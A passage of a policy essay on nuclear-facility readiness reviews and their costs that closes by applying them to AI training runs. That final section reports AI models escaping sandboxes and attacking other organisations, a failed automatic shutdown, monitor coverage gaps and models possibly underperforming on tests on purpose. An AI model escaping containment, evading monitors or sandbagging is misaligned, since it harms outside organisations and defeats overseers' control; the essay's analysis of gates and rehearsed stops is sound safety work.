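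The weather changed after the readiness conference. On 27 January the forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). That evening Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it. Four Thiokol managers then decided, without the engineers, to recommend a launch. The launch director and three other senior officials later told the Commission that they had not known of the objection.

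The written scope of the process was reasonable because it included problems on earlier flights, but project managers could keep a problem out by deciding that it was acceptable. The evidence about cold O-rings was incomplete, but it convinced most of the engineers who knew the joint best.

The lack of independence was a more serious weakness. The people who certified the boosters had made them or managed the project, and the officials above them mostly relied on those certificates. A DOE review team talks to operators and engineers directly, so it might have met one who was worried. The final decision was also poor. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to satisfy a major customer.

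The launch director testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the limit. That was easier to say after the accident, but NASA did have a written list of conditions that could stop a launch. If someone had added the 53°F limit to it months earlier, the engineers would not have had to persuade NASA, their customer, the night before the launch. The same reasoning supports setting acceptable ranges before a hold point.

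### Does preparing for a review make a facility safer?

Supporters of readiness reviews can reply that the findings leave out most of the benefit. Managers who know reviewers are coming will write missing procedures and hold extra drills. Suppose a facility has 100 faults when its managers learn of a review. If they correct 70 and the reviewers find ten of the remaining 30, the review has led to 80 corrections, but only ten appear in the report. Another facility might start with 30 faults, correct none in advance and receive an identical report.

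This is plausible, and a little evidence supports it. Conway reported that the Board's staff complained that the contractor's review in Nevada "drove the facility toward readiness instead of verifying readiness". Their complaint implies that the facility had improved. The fusion laboratory at Princeton, which did well in its formal review after an earlier dry run, may be another example.

Other cases are less encouraging. The W79 team at Pantex knew for a year that DOE would come back, but the Board's staff saw little progress. The W87 project had already been through two internal reviews and still had some of the same faults. Managers may also prepare mainly for what reviewers will look at, and some of the improvement can fade after the reviewers leave, as it did with the casting crew at Los Alamos.

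If preparation is the main benefit, DOE might get much of it more cheaply by choosing starts at random for a full review and giving contractors little notice. Managers would then have to be ready for every start, but they would prepare seriously only if reviewers sometimes refused permission, as they did at Pantex in 1993.

Researchers could measure the effect of preparation by counting a facility's faults when managers learn of a review, when the reviewers arrive, and six months after the start. They would also need similar facilities without reviews for comparison. DOE's recent Order 425.1F will provide some as sites adopt it, because it removes the department-wide review requirement for category 3 facilities but keeps it for many category 2 facilities. If violations of operating limits then rose in category 3 but not in category 2, that would be much better evidence than any single accident.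 The comparison would depend on contractors reporting violations as carefully as before and on DOE letting outsiders see the reports.

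## What the reviews cost and how far they can be shortened

Nobody has measured how many accidents readiness reviews prevent, and there are few published figures on their cost. That cost has four parts: the reviewers' pay, which comes from DOE or the contractor; the contractor's preparation; the work of correcting problems the reviewers find; and any delay in starting the facility. These are easily confused with the cost of making the facility safe in the first place, which is usually much larger.

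### Four costs

The review team is probably the cheapest part. There seems to be no published price for a typical team, partly because reviews vary so much. Under the 2010 order, the U.S. Department of Energy described lighter reviews ranging from a simple checklist to something close to a full operational readiness review. Ten reviewers working the normal three-week schedule in the 2026 order would cost roughly $240,000, assuming $8,000 a week each in pay and travel. Planning might double that. At the same rate, Jefferson Lab's 2025 review, with eight people for three days, would have cost about $40,000.

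The contractor's preparation is harder to price because most of it would be necessary without a review. A plutonium laboratory, for example, always needs correct procedures and trained operators. The contractor's cost for the review is only the extra work, such as writing the review plan, collecting evidence and taking staff off their jobs for interviews. DOE and GAO do not appear to have published a figure for this extra work at any facility.

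The same problem arises with corrections. If reviewers find a broken alarm, the contractor would have had to repair it anyway, so the review only changed the date. A correction is a cost of the review only if the contractor would not otherwise have made it, and then the safety it provides also counts as a benefit.

Delay can cost far more than the other three. A facility that hasn't started still needs guards, maintenance and paid operators, and whatever it was meant to replace has to keep running. At the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, a new uranium building is eight years late. GAO reports that the contractor estimates it will cost about $463 million to keep operating safely in the old one, which dates from 1945. If that sum covers roughly the eight years of delay, waiting costs a little over $1 million a week. Waiting can also be dangerous, because people go on working in a building that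 predates modern safety codes. Readiness reviews did not cause this delay, which NNSA blamed on poor contractor performance, late notice of rising costs and a shortage of workers.

A review delays startup only if it is still under way when everything else is finished. If electricians need another month in the control room, a three-week review of the fuel store during that month causes no delay.

### K Reactor and TREAT

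K Reactor at Savannah River made tritium, a radioactive gas that increases the power of nuclear warheads. In August 1988, operators at a neighbouring reactor carried on with a startup although the reactor was behaving in ways they could not explain. DOE then kept all three of the site's usable reactors shut while it improved their equipment, training and management. K Reactor was to restart first. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991) traces how the date slipped:

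| Date of forecast | Expected restart |
|---|---|
| June 1989 | September 1990 |
| May 1990 | December 1990 |
| February 1991 | Summer 1991 |

The Los Angeles Times' *Savannah Nuclear Site Cleared to Resume Production* (1991) reports that Energy Secretary Watkins did not give the go-ahead until December 1991.

Most of the delays that GAO describes came from the condition of the plant and the way the contractor, Westinghouse, managed the work. Westinghouse developed its test programme late, partly because it had expected to reuse the previous contractor's procedures, many of which were unsuitable. Workers often had to do the same task several times. In September 1990, 84% of the reactor's preventive maintenance was overdue. Tests of new amplifiers for monitoring the control rods were due to finish by the end of May 1990, but the amplifiers kept failing and the tests did not finish until mid-January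 1991. DOE could not have restarted the reactor in December 1990 even if this work had gone well, because it had not completed an environmental impact statement.

DOE planned its readiness review in three stages over the last 12 weeks before the restart. The team would look at the site's programmes first, then, three weeks later, at procedures and the operators' knowledge. About five weeks before the restart, it would begin a two-week assessment of people and equipment at work. Most of this would have overlapped with other preparations, and GAO did not list the readiness review among the causes of delay.

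Other safety reviews did add work. DOE was also writing a safety evaluation of the whole restart, and by October 1990 Westinghouse counted about 100 more items that it had to resolve. None of them delayed the restart in Westinghouse's schedule, but its panel of outside advisers feared that they would. The items included the reactor's ability to withstand an earthquake, so many were probably worth resolving, but a contractor can fairly object to receiving that many new requirements halfway through a project.

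During an attempt to restart the reactor in December 1991, 150 gallons of radioactive cooling water leaked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Restart of Reactor That Makes Tritium*. The reactor did run again, according to the title of Butler's 1994 letter to *Physics Today*, *Savannah River's K Reactor was Restarted*, but only briefly. In March 1993 a new Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, put it in cold standby, from which it was unlikely to return.

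By then DOE had spent about $1.5 billion on repairing and modernising K Reactor, and $75 million on a cooling tower that it would never use (Lippman, 1993, *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut; 1,200 Layoffs Set*). GAO's larger figure of $3.2 billion for 1989 to 1993 covers both restarting and operating the site's reactors, so it does not show what the readiness review cost. Even an expensive review, at $5 million, would have cost about 0.3% of the $1.5 billion.

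DOE gave up on the reactor because the Cold War had ended and it needed much less tritium. John Tuck, who had overseen the weapons plants under Watkins, told Lippman it was unfair to call the money wasted, because critics had to consider when the decisions were made. This is a good defence of the decisions made in 1989, but a weaker one of those made later. By February 1991 GAO's *Nuclear material* had reported that tritium requirements had fallen dramatically, and that DOE could take more time to resolve safety questions and decide when to restart the reactors. Delay therefore did little harm, and was perhaps even useful, because it gave DOE time to find out that it hardly needed the reactor. Reconsidering in 1991 whether the reactor was needed could have saved far more money than shortening the review.

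The restart of the Transient Reactor Test Facility (TREAT) in Idaho is more encouraging. TREAT exposes samples of nuclear fuel to short bursts of power so that researchers can see how the fuel behaves in an accident. It stopped operating in 1994, DOE decided in February 2014 to restart it, and it reached criticality again in November 2017. The project finished about a year ahead of schedule and under budget. The reactor had been idle for 23 years, far past the limit at which DOE's 2010 order required a review, so a project can meet that requirement and still finish early.

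The two reactors are too different for a comparison of their costs to reveal much about reviews. TREAT is a small, air-cooled research reactor, while K Reactor was a large production reactor with years of neglected maintenance. Researchers also still wanted TREAT when it was ready. The comparison does suggest that the schedule depends much more on the facility's condition, and on how well its managers understand that condition when they set a date, than on the review.

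### When a review pays for itself

A simple test is to compare the expected loss that a review prevents with what the review costs. It pays if

p × L > C + D

Here *L* is the loss from an accident, *C* is the direct cost of the review and *D* is the cost of the delay. *p* is how much the review reduces the probability of an accident. If the probability is one in 200 without the review and one in 400 with it, *p* is one in 400.

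Suppose a serious accident at a laboratory would cost $2 billion, including the harm to people. The team costs $0.5 million, the extra preparation $1 million and the extra corrections $0.5 million, so *C* is $2 million. The review delays the start by four weeks at $1 million a week, so *D* is $4 million. These numbers are invented, though the weekly cost is close to the rough figure for Y-12.

| Case | Expected loss prevented | Total cost | Result |
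|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers, with *p* at 1 in 400 | $5 million | $6 million | Loses $1 million |
| The team costs twice as much | $5 million | $6.5 million | Loses $1.5 million |
| Two weeks of delay instead of four | $5 million | $4 million | Gains $1 million |
| *p* is 1 in 4,000 | $0.5 million | $6 million | Loses $5.5 million |
| *p* is 1 in 40 | $50 million | $6 million | Gains $44 million |
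| An accident would cost $20 billion | $50 million | $6 million | Gains $44 million |

Delay is the largest cost, but *p* and *L* have much more effect on the result. Multiplying either by ten turns a small loss into a large gain. Analysts can estimate *L* from the safety basis and the cost of past clean-ups, but they have almost no evidence for *p*. Two honest people could easily choose values of *p* that differ by a factor of 100, and agreeing on the cost of the team would not resolve that difference.

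Because *p* is so uncertain, the test is most useful when its result doesn't depend on the exact value. A facility whose worst accident would cost $10 million should not have a $6 million review, because the review would have to reduce the chance of that accident by 60 percentage points to justify its cost. If the worst accident would cost $20 billion, the same review would only have to reduce the chance by 0.03 percentage points. This is the best argument for matching the depth of a review to the hazard.

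Managers see the cost of delay every week, while an accident is unlikely to happen during their time in the job and would partly harm other people. Estimates of *p* therefore deserve a little suspicion when they come from the people waiting to start.

### Which weeks to cut

DOE can apply the same test to a single week of a review. If an accident would cost $2 billion, cutting a week to save $1 million is worthwhile if it increases the chance of an accident by less than one in 2,000.

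The Department of Energy (DOE) should cut the time that review plans spend waiting for a decision, because the wait does nothing for safety. Some of its recent changes do this. Under Order 425.1F, DOE expects officials to decide on a review plan within 30 days and on a request for an exemption from the order within 14 days. An exemption also needs the agreement of a senior safety official, so the deadline speeds up the decision without removing that check. However, an official with 14 days to judge an unusual case might approve it to meet the deadline.

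Time on site is different because this is when reviewers see people at work. The department normally allows one week on site, while the plan for K Reactor allowed two. For a complicated facility, a second week would cost about $80,000 for a team of ten at the rate assumed earlier, plus $1 million for the delay. It would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $2 billion accident by about one in 1,900. The order does not mention complexity as a reason for a longer schedule.

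The largest saving comes from holding one review instead of two. If a second review costs $1 million and adds eight weeks (the gap between reviews in DOE's 2003 timeline), dropping that review saves $9 million. With $2 billion at stake, the second review would have to lower the chance of an accident by about one in 220 to be worth keeping. That seems unlikely, since the first team would already have found many of the faults. With $20 billion at stake, a reduction of one in 2,200 would be enough, which is much more plausible given what second teams found at Pantex and in Nevada. One review is probably enough for many ordinary restarts, while a first start with a very large possible accident may well justify two, but the 2026 order does not distinguish between these cases.

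### The race to 4 July 2026

The recent changes began with reactors. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump set a goal for three new advanced reactors to reach criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. DOE set up the Reactor Pilot Program, in which private companies build test reactors under DOE's authority without first obtaining an NRC licence.

In August 2025 the Office of Nuclear Energy at the Department of Energy (DOE) issued its own shorter rules. *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025) is the standard for how the office authorises nuclear facilities. The office's readiness order replaced successive reviews by the contractor and DOE with a single review by one of them.

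Four reactors met the deadline. Antares's Mark-0 reached criticality on 4 June 2026. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 and Deployable Energy's Unity followed later that month, and Aalo's Aalo-X reached criticality early on 4 July, the day of the deadline, according to the Department of Energy (2026). All four sustained chain reactions in real nuclear fuel, but Mark-0 and Aalo-X ran at zero power.

The developers make a reasonable case for moving quickly. Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, said that the hard part of nuclear power had never been the physics and that the country had forgotten how to build. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. Jordan Bramble, who runs Antares, said the company had learned a great deal about its suppliers, getting a reactor approved, and the reactor's physics. Engineers learn from building things, and a company that has to wait five years for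 its first measurement may run out of money or lose the people who designed the reactor.

The Department of Energy (DOE) claimed more than this in its announcement about Mark-0, saying that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". A zero-power test cannot confirm this because it does not test the cooling. Later in the announcement, DOE mentioned the further tests and the NRC licence that Antares would need before selling reactors.

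The NRC has some contact with these projects before then. Camacho (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* that guidance the NRC released in January 2026 lets its staff observe DOE's reactor reviews, ask questions and submit comments. This gives the NRC an early look at reactors it may later have to license, and it means that people who don't share the DOE reviewers' deadline can observe and question their work.

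DOE adopted nearly the same readiness rules for all its category 1 and 2 facilities on 5 August 2026, 32 days after Aalo's success. The earlier order, from August 2025, allowed the head of the Office of Nuclear Energy or the Secretary to ask DOE's internal inspection office to review a start independently. The department-wide order mentions that office only as a possible recipient of the final report, though other DOE rules may still let it inspect. But the new order requires every DOE team to record the lessons of its review, which was optional under the earlier one.

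### The argument over the new rules

DOE presents the change as part of a wider effort, originally called Project Velocity, to simplify how its sites work. The first phase revised or cancelled about 58 directives, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). In its notice about the changes, DOE said that modernisation did not mean weakening its commitment to safety management and that it would apply requirements in a smarter way.

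The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) adds that Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others had complained for more than 30 years about needless complexity in its directives. This is a strong point, because GAO has also criticised DOE for being too lax and has no obvious reason to want weak rules. Complicated rules can also harm safety, since paperwork leaves people less time to check equipment. However, a general complaint about complexity does not show that one of the two readiness reviews was unnecessary. DOE developed the changes with laboratory leaders, who know where time is wasted but also run the operations under review. The announcement does not estimate how many hours or how much money the changes would save.

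Critics think Project Velocity has a different purpose. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), an online briefing held in November, introduced the project as an apparent attempt to weaken safety rules and oversight while DOE increases weapons production. The association recalled that during the Cold War the government shielded the weapons plants from outside scrutiny to produce more, and that workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm. Joyce Connery, who chaired the Safety Board from 2021 to 2025, spoke at the briefing.

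The association campaigns on nuclear weapons, and its accusation is about the whole initiative, not the readiness order specifically. Its historical argument is still relevant, because DOE set up the present system of reviews after production had taken priority over safety at places like Rocky Flats. The critics have not identified an accident that resulted from the shorter reviews, but this is weak evidence in DOE's favour because the department-wide order is only four months old and applies at a site only after DOE adds it to the contract.

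The Safety Board would be the natural body to settle some of this, but in 2025 it lacked a quorum. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In August 2025 it had two, and one of their terms was due to end that October, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The Board's *35th Annual Report to Congress* (2025) warned that losing its quorum for the second time in two years compromised its ability to provide sustained, independent oversight. A special law let it keep certain powers without a quorum for up to a year. The Board had already lost its quorum when it sent its annual report on 30 July 2025, so that year must have ended before DOE approved the new readiness order, unless Congress extended it.

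By late August 2026 the Board had one member left and could not issue formal recommendations, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an article on the campaigning website nuclear-news. The article blames administrations of both parties for the empty seats. In November the Arms Control Association was still complaining that the White House had not nominated enough members. A formal recommendation, 92-6, led DOE to write its rules for readiness reviews, and the Board can no longer issue one about how DOE has changed those rules.

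The Board still has expert staff, about 110 people in all in 2025, but DOE has refused them some of the information they need. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the Board's chair told Congress that summer that DOE had denied the Board unredacted reports from top officials, operational databases and the schedules of highly hazardous activities. The schedules matter a great deal for readiness reviews, because outsiders who don't know that a start is coming cannot watch the review or ask why there isn't one.

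### What a few low-power starts can show

The four reactor starts are good evidence that a company and DOE can get a small reactor to criticality quickly under the shorter rules, which people could reasonably doubt before June 2026. The starts also suggest that much of the time earlier projects took was not physically necessary, and they gave the designers measurements to compare with their calculations.

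Four starts without an accident are very weak evidence about accident rates. The chance of an accident per start could still be as high as about 53%, at 95% confidence. Nobody believes it is close to that high, but the reasons come from physics and the long history of small reactors. Those reasons would be just as strong if DOE had held two reviews for each reactor or none.

The starts are not a clean test of shorter reviews either, because the executive order, the companies' own money, the Idaho laboratory's help and the Energy Secretary's attention also sped them up. With no similar group of reactors under the old order for comparison, it is impossible to tell how many weeks the new readiness order saved. A fixed public deadline can also lead managers to declare readiness too early, as schedule pressure did at Pantex. There is some evidence that DOE did not base its decisions only on the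 deadline. Oklo's Groves reactor, another project in the programme, missed it by a month, and DOE then kept the reactor under hold points until November.

The most important limit is the size of the possible accident. A reactor that has run only at zero power holds little radioactive material, so *L* is small and the cost test favours a short review. DOE has now extended almost the same rules to plutonium laboratories and weapons plants, where *L* can be far larger. Four successes with a small *L* are weak evidence for cases where *L* is large. Reviewers can still go deeper at these sites if the approved plan calls for it.

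Better evidence will come when these companies raise the power of their reactors and when the weapons sites begin to use the new order. For each start, DOE could record how long the review took, how many days it delayed work that was otherwise ready, what the team and the preparation cost, and what went wrong in the first year of operation. The review teams already have to write down their lessons, and adding the cost figures would take perhaps another afternoon.

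## Could a readiness review govern a large AI training run?

A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces or substantially changes an AI model. Like a reactor start, it has a scheduled date, expensive equipment ready for use, and a team that wants to begin. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's product launches before resigning, argued in October 2026 that the leading AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant. A company could copy one part of that rigour, the readiness review, fairly directly. How useful the review would be depends on what can go wrong before a model is released.

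### Stages of a run and what can go wrong in them

A run usually begins with pretraining. The model starts as billions of numbers, called weights, with random values. It processes a huge amount of text, and software keeps adjusting the weights so the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The computers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so engineers can resume from it if the hardware fails. Each checkpoint is also a working model that someone could test or steal.

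Post-training then makes the model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To learn programming, the model needs tools, such as a computer to run its code on. Engineers normally confine these tools to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. At this stage the model is already taking actions, although it may not have finished the training meant to make it safe.

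Theft is a danger from the first useful checkpoint. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards, and the owner cannot get the copy back. The weights become more valuable as training continues, so security at the start has to be good enough for the finished model.

AI models have already caused harm through their own actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from testing environments in 2026 and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives about security months earlier. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the release on time. The same schedule pressure led the W87 team at Pantex to begin its review too early.

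A model can also turn out to have abilities that nobody predicted. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. A review held just before release would have been too late to decide how securely to train that model.

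### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act can require a company to tell a regulator about a training run before it ends. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that companies can know this before training is complete because they allocate computing power in advance. The Commission's AI Office therefore expects them to estimate the total computation before a large run starts, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

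The advance estimate matters because a large cluster crosses the threshold quickly. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second in total and reach 10²⁵ in just under three days. If the two weeks began only then, the Commission might not hear about the run until its 17th day.

Even if a company notifies the Commission early, the Commission doesn't decide whether training can start, and the company can begin without waiting for a reply. In DOE's terms, the notice is closer to the old startup notification report than to permission. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, so it may also change.

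Companies can show they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. In the version published in July 2025, signatories agree to run lighter tests at trigger points during development, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute, and to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This resembles a series of hold points, but the company chooses the points and the standard for passing them.

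### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has published the most detailed plans for a gate on training, largely in response to its own accidents. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, regardless of release plans. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders advises on the safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The rule takes effect only after a model reaches the threshold, so it cannot govern the start of the training run that gets it there. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

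That month OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned RL run while using smaller ones to test its safeguards and study how the models behaved. Staff reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could resume, much as Los Alamos cleared its plutonium operations to resume separately.

After another escape, on 20 September, the company published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any RL run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Ideally these documents would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*,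 a Chinese news report, sets out the procedure that OpenAI was introducing:

1. Before an RL run starts or continues, the training team writes a safety case covering the model's training in good behaviour, its containment and its monitoring.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
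3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new discovery could undermine the case, the company must immediately begin its plan for pausing every affected run.

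The duty to answer the dissent goes further than DOE's rule, which lets an official approve a start without replying to a minority opinion. But the review is less independent than DOE's, because the dissenter belongs to the team and the leaders with a veto work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI also calls safety cases an aspiration, so it may approve runs on less evidence than a full case would need.

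Two later OpenAI documents deal mainly with other stages. The risk process in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, applies to models the company has released and some it uses internally. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards from training to release, with sandboxes as the main protection during research.

Anthropic has moved in the other direction. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its deployed models. The April revision states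 that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it.

A freedom to pause is much weaker than a duty, because nobody can check whether the company has complied with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and thinks the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on. Under a second April revision, a trust that helps govern Anthropic can now request an external review of a risk report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. But a report on deployed models comes after their training.

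For Google DeepMind, the best available guide is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It describes testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. Because it describes several companies' policies in general terms, it is weaker evidence about Google DeepMind than the other two companies' own texts are about them. Testing during a run works as a hold point only if a bad result stops the run.

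### Triggers and prerequisites for a training review

A trigger based only on compute would miss some important changes. OpenAI observed in 2025 that it could sometimes improve its models without a major new training run. A company could reasonably require a review before any of the following:

- a run that takes a model's total training compute above a set amount, counting earlier runs on the same model;
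- the first large-scale use of a new training method;
- an RL run that gives the model new tools or wider access to networks;
- a restart after a stop for safety reasons.

Counting earlier runs prevents a company from splitting one large run into two that fall just below the limit. Resuming an unchanged run from its last checkpoint should not require a review, because hardware fails often in a large cluster. DOE gives a similar exemption for short interruptions.

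The prerequisites should be conditions that a stranger can check. The table suggests some, with their status in late 2026.

| Prerequisite | What a reviewer could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | Compare it with the chips booked and the planned length of the run | Verifiable |
| Security of the weights | Test whether one employee acting alone can copy a dummy set of weights | Access rules are verifiable; no accepted standard for resisting a capable state |
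| Isolation | Try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox | A test can find a gap but cannot prove that there are none |
| Monitoring | Compare the list of jobs that use tools with the list of monitored jobs | Coverage is verifiable; no accepted standard for how much misbehaviour a monitor must catch |
| Test plan | Look for dated tests, written stopping results and a named decision-maker | The plan is verifiable; no accepted way to show that the tests reveal everything a model can do |
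| People able to stop the run | Telephone them at 3 a.m. | Verifiable |
| Rehearsed stop | Plant an alert and time how long the run continues | Verifiable, but with no agreed time limit |
| Evidence that the model will behave as intended | Read the developer's argument and try to refute it | No accepted standard |

Despite these gaps, the verifiable parts of a readiness review would have been useful in 2026. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run that used tools. A reviewer could have discovered this by comparing a list of those runs with a list of monitored runs, without knowing how a model might escape. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as one it calls Sol.

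Measuring how well the monitor works is harder. If reviewers plant 60 examples of misbehaviour in the logs and the monitor catches them all, it could still miss up to about 5% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. Reviewers would also learn little about how well it catches kinds of misbehaviour they had not imagined.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially as risks now emerge during development. The institute hopes to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, which are still missing. Until they exist, a review team would have to report what it had verified separately from what it had only judged.

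### Why the stop needs a rehearsal

A model's escape from containment on 20 September is a good argument for testing the automatic shutdown before a training run starts. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

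Under the policy OpenAI published in August, staff were rightly expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, but the shutdown was broken. A rehearsal might well have exposed the fault, and it would also have tested whether the people on duty checked that the run had stopped.

By November OpenAI had a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Training now takes place offline, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The 35-second limit is a good prerequisite because anyone can check it with a stopwatch, but it covers only the time after the command is given. A full rehearsal should run from the alert until every process has stopped, and staff on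 duty should not know in advance when it will happen.

### Hold points at checkpoints

Checkpoints give a training team natural places for hold points like those in a reactor's start, since engineers can test a saved copy without changing the original. One possible sequence is:

| Hold point | What the team checks | Example of a result that stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| After a trial run with 1% of the planned compute | Whether monitoring, records and the stop work together | The run continues for more than a minute after the stop command |
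| At each doubling of compute in pretraining | The model's skills against written predictions | It solves more hacking tasks than the predicted range allows |
| Before the model first uses tools | Isolation, and the monitor's performance on planted cases | Testers find any route to the internet |
| Before each extension of tool access | The record of the model's behaviour so far | The model has made a confirmed attempt to leave its sandbox |

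Suppose the team predicts that the model will solve between 15% and 25% of a set of hacking tasks at the next hold point, but it solves 45%. The security plan may have relied on that prediction, so the run stops until someone outside the team decides whether the protection is still adequate. A score of 2% also needs an explanation, because the test may be broken or the model may be doing badly on purpose. 卜 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour.

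Doubling is a practical rule because it requires few stops. On the cluster described earlier, pretraining reaches 10²⁵ operations after about three days, and the total then doubles by days 6, 12 and 23. The team can often let pretraining continue while it tests a copy, since a model without tools can do little beyond producing text. If the result is bad, the company can return to the checkpoint, having wasted a day of computing. Once the model has tools, the team should pause training during the test, because the model could do harm if training continued.

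### The cost of idle chips

At $2.50 an hour each, 100,000 chips cost $6 million a day. Leaving them idle during a three-week review would cost $126 million. Ten reviewers would cost $240,000 for those three weeks at the rate assumed earlier for a DOE team. AI specialists are better paid, but even at five times that rate the team would cost $1.2 million, about 1% of the cost of the delay.

The reviewers should therefore do nearly all their work while the company is still preparing. They can check the monitoring, the test plan and access to the weights while the chips are running another job. They need the cluster only for the rehearsal, which might take half a day.

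| Arrangement | Idle time | Total cost with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Review while the cluster waits | 21 days | $127.2 million |
| Review during preparation, then a rehearsal | Half a day | $4.2 million |
| The same, with four half-day hold points | 2.5 days | $16.2 million |

Under the cost test for DOE's reviews, if a serious accident would cost $10 billion, the review that leaves the cluster idle would have to reduce the accident's probability by about one in 79 to be worthwhile. The review during preparation would have to reduce it by only one in 2,400, or one in 600 with the hold points.

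Unplanned stops are expensive too. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after an 11-day suspension, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). On the imaginary cluster, 11 idle days would cost $66 million. A gate costing $16.2 million would pay for itself if it prevented one such stop in every four runs, even if it never prevented an accident. OpenAI's actual cost could have been lower if it used the chips for other work, or higher if its clusters are larger.

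Monitoring may cost more than the whole review. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run a model. If half of the imaginary cluster were running monitored models, this would cost $600,000 a day, or $36 million over 60 days. OpenAI has accepted this expense, so cost is a poor reason to skip a well-timed review.

Besides the cost of the chips, a three-week delay can matter in a race with competitors, and a company that has announced a release date may lose customers if it misses that date. These losses are harder to estimate, and they are another reason to begin the review early.

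### Reviewing a hazard that is unknown at the start

DOE's reviewers work from an approved hazard analysis, but nobody can write a complete one for a model that doesn't exist yet. Reviewers of a training run could confirm every prerequisite in the table and still not know whether the model could defeat the sandbox. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

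Supporters of a gate can answer that operators start reactors in steps for a similar reason. The first review only has to confirm that the protection is good enough for the first step and that the team will stop if the results differ from its predictions. OpenAI followed this reasoning in August when it held back its largest run and did smaller ones first.

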